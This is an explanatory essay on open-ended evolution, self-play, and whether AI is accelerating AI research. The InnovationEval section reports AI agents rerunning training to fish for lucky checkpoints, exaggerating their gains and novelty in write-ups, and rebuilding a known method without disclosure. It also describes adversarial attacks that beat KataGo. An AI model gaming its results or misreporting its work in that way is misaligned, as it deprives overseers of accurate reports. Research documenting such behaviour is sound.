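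The shadow has as many births and deaths as Echo, but a genotype can last there only by luck. The difference between the counters therefore estimates how much survival in Echo is due to adaptation. In one run, a count of about 210,000 was equally likely to come from either population, and higher counts were more likely to come from Echo. Bedau and colleagues treated counts above that level as evidence of adaptation.

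The shadow often contained more genotypes than Echo because it did not favor well-adapted ones. Anyone who counted only genotypes would have rated random selection above natural selection. At the highest mutation rates, almost every newborn in Echo had a unique genotype, yet survival was no better than in the shadow. Useful genotypes could not spread because agents' offspring nearly always had different ones. Adaptation also disappeared when there was almost no mutation, since usually only one genotype existed at a time. Echo did better than its shadow only at intermediate mutation rates, and only when agents interacted often and needed a fairly large amount of resources to keep running. Even under these conditions, Echo's diversity stopped growing.

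Bedau and colleagues contrasted this with the fossil record, using one database of 7,111 biological families and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. They classified the fossil record, unlike Echo, as showing unbounded adaptive activity. But Earth has no neutral shadow, so they assumed that a family had to be well adapted to leave fossils at all. They also warned that recent fossils are more plentiful, which can make diversity seem to grow faster than it did.

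Even if the classification is right, it does not mean that organisms kept getting better at any one task. Total activity grew because the number of families grew, while the average activity per family, measured by how long families had lasted, stayed bounded. The record suggests a growing variety of successful ways to live, which is closer to mastering more tasks than to improving at one.

A system can also pass the test without being impressive. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes a series of toy models that eventually showed unbounded activity by Bedau and colleagues' measures. Maley found their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must require something more.

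### Bacteria in a constant environment

A laboratory experiment gives better evidence of sustained improvement. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move a small sample of each population to fresh liquid with the same limited supply of sugar. They also freeze samples regularly, so they can revive the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants in the same flask. They measure fitness as the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's during that competition.

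In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves with the results from 50,000 generations. One levelled off at a maximum, and the other, a power law, slowed down but had no upper limit. The power law fitted better. It has the form

w(t) = (bt + 1)^a

where w is fitness after t generations, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. To see how slowly such a curve can rise, take a = 0.1 and b = 0.005. Fitness is then about 1.7 after 50,000 generations, 2.2 after 500,000 and 2.8 after five million. Each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by only 1.26.

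A curve that fits old data may predict new data badly, so Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, checked the prediction against another 10,000 generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions. The power law again did better. The experiment's website, The LTEE, concludes that fitness can rise "forever", or at least for a very long time, even in a constant environment. Wiser (2015) found the same pattern in Avida's simplest and most complex environments.

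The fit does not explain why progress slows. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone barely distinguishes explanations in which earlier mutations change the effects of later ones from explanations in which they don't. Without knowing the cause, researchers can't be confident that the curve will keep its shape for millions of generations. Bacteria also need time to copy their DNA, so growth presumably has some physical limit that the curve leaves out.

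The experiment shows that evolution can keep producing improvements under a fixed test for tens of thousands of generations, but not that novelty alone would have had this effect. New mutants appear all the time, but those that grow more slowly tend to disappear, however unusual they are. The fitness measurements also come from the environment where the bacteria evolved, so they don't show whether the gains transfer to a different one.

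### What one success can tell us

Lenski could have reported it if the bacteria had stopped improving after a year, but if intelligence had failed to evolve on Earth, nobody would have been here to report it. Shulman and Bostrom examine how this affects the argument that evolution shows human-level AI is feasible.

Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might require so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, every intelligent species that examines its own past finds that evolution produced intelligence.

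Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Imagine a billion planets like Earth, and suppose that intelligence evolves on half of them if it is easy and on exactly one if it is hard. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that was easy or hard, so this observation doesn't favour either theory. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours theories on which more observers exist. If each planet with intelligence has the same number of observers, this multiplies the odds of the easy theory over the hard one by 500 million.

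Shulman and Bostrom note that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Another startling result of the self-indication assumption is that anyone who gives any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Someone who accepts the assumption can still use evolution as strong evidence that intelligence isn't extremely hard to produce. Others have to look for evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee.

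Convergent evolution provides some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. People could have evolved even if octopuses had remained simple, so clever octopuses are evidence against theories on which memory or tool use is very hard to evolve. But octopuses, crows, elephants and people all inherited nervous systems from the same early ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although people may have prevented this by taking over the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but that it could still be extremely hard.

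Even if evolution was likely to succeed on Earth, copying the process could take too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform about 10¹⁶. They expect that engineers could reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. The reductions they describe come largely from directing the search better, and producing more variety would not give the same reductions. For example, engineers could select for intelligence with a series of gradually harder tests and avoid mutations known to be lethal.

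### Stronger players and players that win in circles

Self-play avoids the problem of observer selection because researchers can run it many times and see when it fails. In the simplest form of self-play, a program trains a new player to beat the current one, then trains another to beat that player, and so on. This produces lasting improvement only if a player that beats the latest one is also better against other opponents.

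Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to separate the two. They consider games in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game is the sum of a transitive part, in which some players are simply stronger, and a cyclic part, which works like rock-paper-scissors. If φ(v, w) is the payoff to player v against player w, then

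φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here f(v) is v's strength, and c(v, w) is the cyclic remainder, which averages zero for every player across all opponents. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to the training of language models. It defines f(v) as v's average payoff against all players and proves that this split is unique.

For example, let player A beat B by 3 points and B beat C by 3, while A and C draw. If each player also counts as drawing against itself, the average payoffs are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Subtracting the differences between these strengths from the winning margins leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2.

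| Match | Payoff | Difference in strength | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

C is the weakest player on average but still draws with A, because its advantage in the cycle cancels its lack of strength.

Most real games seem to have both a transitive and a cyclic part. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places them on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic and argues that they are largely transitive. *A-PSRO* (2023) warns that programs that learn through small improvements often get stuck repeating the same cycle of strategies in the cyclic part.

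### Winning every time without improving

Balduzzi and colleagues' disc game has no transitive part. In a simple version, each strategy is a point on a circle, and its payoff is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from it to its opponent. A strategy therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise.

In this game, self-play can keep finding winning strategies by moving one radian (about 57 degrees) clockwise around the circle each time. Every new strategy beats its predecessor by sin 1, or about 0.84, and differs from all earlier ones because no whole number of radians adds up to a whole number of turns. But each strategy's wins against half the circle exactly cancel its losses against the other half.

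| Number of turns | Against its predecessor | Against the original strategy | Average against all strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.76 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | −0.96 | 0 |

After four turns, the latest strategy loses to the original, even though each one beat the strategy before it. The series can continue forever, although later strategies must fit into smaller and smaller gaps between earlier ones. Someone who watched only the matches between consecutive strategies would see constant progress. Selection is at work, since each strategy must beat the last to replace it, but it is tested against only that opponent.

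Playing more matches doesn't entirely remove this problem. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better, and will discover the cycle only when scissors appears. A player that has beaten everyone so far may therefore belong to a cycle whose other members haven't all appeared yet.

Their remedy is to improve a population of players instead of looking for a single best one. They count a new player as adding diversity only if it changes the results of matches. A second copy of scissors adds no diversity, and they say they aren't interested in players that "lose in new and surprising ways". Their method trains each of the more useful players against the opponents it already beats, to develop its strengths. They tested it on two games in which players divide limited resources between several contests. It did better than a method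 that trained players against a weighted mix of the population, and both did far better than ordinary self-play.

Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, varied how much success depended on the opponent in a simulated world where patterns of cells compete for space on a grid. The winner copies itself over the loser, with mutations. Normally a fixed rule gives every pattern an arbitrary score, and the higher score wins. The researchers changed the rule in some contests so that the result depended on the particular pair of patterns. When every contest on the grid worked this way, patterns stayed small and simple, and hardly any type became dominant. The researchers think this happened because such contests don't create a consistent ranking. The runs produced the most distinct patterns when about 40% of contests depended on the pair. Some dependence on opponents may help a search by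 disturbing whatever is dominant, as long as there is also a lasting scale on which patterns can improve.

### What self-play achieved in Go

Go seems to have a large transitive part. Players' ratings predict results well, and a program that beats its predecessor is usually better against other opponents too. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go also determine the winner of every game, so they provide a perfect verifier.

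In this example, open-ended learning did produce superhuman ability, but the results still contained a cycle. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had also learned through self-play. These attackers won nearly all their games against KataGo, human amateurs could beat the attackers, and KataGo could easily beat those amateurs.

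One attack got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. People could learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help. Self-play had not prepared KataGo for it, presumably because copies of KataGo rarely played that way. When researchers later trained Go programs to resist the known attacks, newly trained attackers still beat them.

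KataGo was still far stronger than nearly all human players. Its weakness shows that a program can do well on average against familiar opponents and still almost certainly lose to an unfamiliar one. Capability in a game therefore depends on which opponents we count.

### Programs that fight for memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running. It can copy itself, search for enemies or scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors, and the MAP-Elites algorithm kept the best warrior of each kind.

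The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The collection looked capable because it contained a specialist for almost every opponent, much as coverage in a group of language models can exceed the accuracy of any single answer.

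They then ran self-play. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to beat the previous champions and added it to the list. Across 96 runs, later champions did better on average against 317 human warriors, none of which the researchers used to score the search during self-play rounds. One of the best evolved warriors beat 80% of the human warriors and tied another 4%. This is good evidence that changing opponents can produce general skill. But later champions also had more rounds of search behind them, so some of the gain may have come from the extra search.

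Keeping old opponents reduced the number of cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer such groups when each new warrior had to face as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest one. On the circle, the same requirement would rule out the fourth turn, because that strategy loses to the original.

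Variety still helped within each round, as the search produced weaker warriors when the researchers removed the grid and kept only the single best warrior. But over successive rounds, the champions' general skill increased while their behaviour became less varied. Champions from separate runs increasingly did well and badly against the same human-written opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Champions within each run also changed their behaviour less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowdown, since one more opponent makes less difference to a long list than to a short one. They compare the similarity between runs to convergent evolution, in which different genes can produce similar eyes or wings.

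## Are AI systems that generate research ideas making AI more capable?

Running a Core War program soon shows whether it can survive. Testing an idea for improving AI may take weeks, so people often judge it first by reading a proposal. They can tell from the proposal whether the idea looks new, but not whether it works.

### The same ideas before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well such first judgments hold up. In an earlier study, experts had read proposals for research on language models without knowing whether each came from another expert or an AI. They rated the AI ideas as more novel, more exciting and more likely to be effective than the human ones.

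Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea on one of them. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

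| Score | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas' final scores were also all lower, but those differences are not significant if each project counts once. Three of the four become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but this overstates the evidence because four or five reviewers scored each project. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas looked better as proposals than they were, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

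Random assignment rules out the possibility that scores fell because researchers had picked the highest-scoring proposals. We would expect such scores to fall afterwards, because a high score can be partly luck. Careless work on the AI ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. The researchers with AI ideas did spend less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group, but they reported knowing their topics slightly better.

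After people built the AI ideas, the ideas' novelty scores fell by about 1 point and their effectiveness scores by about 1.9. Effectiveness is the score closest to capability, since reviewers could base it on experimental results. In most cases, a proposal's scores only weakly predicted those of the finished project. The AI ideas that had sounded most exciting as proposals even tended to end up less exciting than the other AI ideas.

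A laboratory that chose between the two groups by expected effectiveness would have preferred the AI ideas by 1.2 points, and then found them 0.7 points behind. Its verifier would have been a person judging proposals, and replacing that person with another AI may not help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which examines AI agents that take a project from an idea to a written paper, concludes that the automated reviewer it used could not be trusted on its own.

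The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that today's models far surpass, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of AI ideas in late 2026. The difficulty of judging an idea before anyone has tried it is less likely to have gone away.

### Looking for a new training method

In that study, people ran all the experiments. InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, gives the whole job to an AI agent, which must think of an idea, program it, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, which Epoch published in October 2026.

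The agents had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers train a language model further after it has learned from a large collection of text. For comparison, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers. The two agents in the main test, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialized AI chip for about four months.

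Epoch measured each agent's gain over a strong existing method as a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. An entirely new idea would score 0% on this measure if it didn't improve on the existing method's score, so the result concerns capability rather than novelty.

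Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents nonetheless reported larger gains than they had made. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random differences between them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Suppose a method leaves the average score unchanged, but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs would still be expected to score about 1.5 points above average. More runs tend to raise the best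 score further, even though the agent has discovered nothing.

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on. Epoch's checks found one small gain, apparently from copying earlier methods, and one failure, but anyone who read only the write-ups would have counted two new techniques that worked.

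Owen and Bye then tried to separate having an idea from carrying it out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so they did not have to invent the technique. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started building SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In another test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Although all three agents already had a good idea, none could make it work well enough to match the original paper's score.

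The test has so far used only one human invention, which Epoch chose after it had succeeded. Many human teams spend months on training methods that fail, and nobody publishes an evaluation of those. The result therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a good piece of human research, but not that they did worse than a typical team would have with the same computing budget. Owen and Bye also stress that models are improving quickly, and think recent ones score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

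### When a better score is the goal

Recursive's first results, from June 2026, came from tasks in which the company gave its system a metric to improve. The metrics were the speed of model training and the speed of code that runs on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. In such tasks, a faster program is better whether or not the idea behind it is new. The system can also measure a run far faster than a reviewer can assess a paper, and Recursive screens the results for lucky runs like those that inflated the scores in InnovationEval.

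These results concern one of the simplest forms of capability, doing the same work with less time and money. They are also useful for self-improvement, because researchers who can train models faster can try more ideas with the same chips. But a speed-up on one benchmark has to carry over to other models and larger training runs before it can make AI development as a whole much faster.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, also keeps an archive of varied agents and filters them by benchmark scores.

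Agents in InnovationEval also had a score to beat, so having a metric doesn't by itself explain why they did badly. They had to beat the score with a new technique, and Epoch's researchers discounted gains that came from luck or went outside the task. Owen and Bye accept that AI can already improve a defined metric when any method counts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a more encouraging example, with better evidence of transfer. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train other language models out of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about half an hour on one chip. It then used the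 results on several safety benchmarks to look for a better method, while trying to preserve the model's general abilities.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used during the search, in longer conversations that tested the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A method that merely exploited one benchmark would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

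Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The human methods did worse than the best AI methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results. So the agents' ideas could outperform human ones when a benchmark could be used to choose between them.

The human baseline in this comparison was eight hours' work, which is weaker than the finished and successful research project that agents were compared with in InnovationEval. The task was also narrower. People had already identified each kind of bad behaviour and built tests for it, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth fixing. The gains were in how safely a model behaved. This counts as a capability if capability means performance on stated tasks, but it doesn't make the model better at designing its successor.

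### Is AI development speeding up?

Individual experiments can't show how much AI speeds up a whole company. An agent that fails to invent a training method may still save researchers weeks of programming. Breaking a speed record may also make little difference if the task wasn't delaying anyone's work. Measuring the overall effect requires tracking how quickly the company's models improve.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's own assessment found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

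This finding doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same speed.

That possibility makes it easier to reconcile the October report with what Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that self-improvement contributed to a faster launch schedule. AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. More frequent launches are weak evidence about capability, because a company can release twice as many models, each with half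 the improvement. The situation may also have changed since the October report, or the chief and the safety team may judge it differently.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data on models, computing and the use of AI.

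METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

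The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from correcting that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

These figures measure capability, so a new idea counts only if it leads to better scores. They don't show what caused the improvement. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Progress has changed pace for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index rose by 14 points per year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for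 non-reasoning models. A new type of model can therefore speed up progress whether people or AI came up with it.

A single jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 10. Progress that year is twice the normal rate, but if the index then goes back to rising by 10 points a year, the average over the two years is only 1.5 times the normal rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with otherwise unchanged progress, could explain the data from publicly released models. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

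Outsiders can't check much of the rest. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR disclosed this and added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published evidence that AI was the main cause of the acceleration is therefore weaker than the published evidence that the acceleration happened. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, though METR has seen far more than they have and took no payment from Anthropic.

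METR's findings don't contradict Google DeepMind's. The two companies may simply have been moving at different speeds.

### Ten times the work for twice the progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast if it has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

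In Cotra's model, capability depends on how much computing goes into training and how efficiently the training methods use it. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If computing keeps contributing 1 unit, better methods have to contribute 3 to double the total to 4, so they must improve three times as fast. If better methods had contributed two-thirds of the progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

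Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(work × computing for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the work needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive. She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar figure, about 12.

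Under the same formula, a hundred times as much work would yield only ten times as many discoveries, and coming up with ideas is only part of the work, so a large increase in ideas might achieve little. If experiments mattered twice as much as work, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times as much work instead of nine. However, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that computing power was not the bottleneck for the agents it studied, so the relative importance of experiments and work probably varies between small projects and the largest AI companies.

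Cotra warns in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. One year of faster progress can't settle whether it will, because that depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder, which is the question behind the complexity brake. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with other material.

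Progress over the next year may also be harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They found that these abilities were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Researchers will need more difficult tests to detect further progress once scores are near the maximum.

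### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ones pile up. Testing then limits how fast research advances, much as people's ability to turn ideas into something usable limits growth in Weitzman's model.

Such a backlog is novelty that nobody has yet turned into capability, but its growth doesn't show that research has become less productive. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, and with AI it thinks of 20 and tests 12. It now tests 50% more hypotheses, but its backlog grows four times as fast. Someone who looked only at the backlog couldn't tell whether the laboratory was testing more hypotheses or only thinking of more, or whether the extra ones were any good.

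Ideas are easier to test in AI research than in many other sciences. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, whereas most AI experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out tests as well as suggest them. But each test uses chips, and a company that trains very large models can run only a few experiments at full size.
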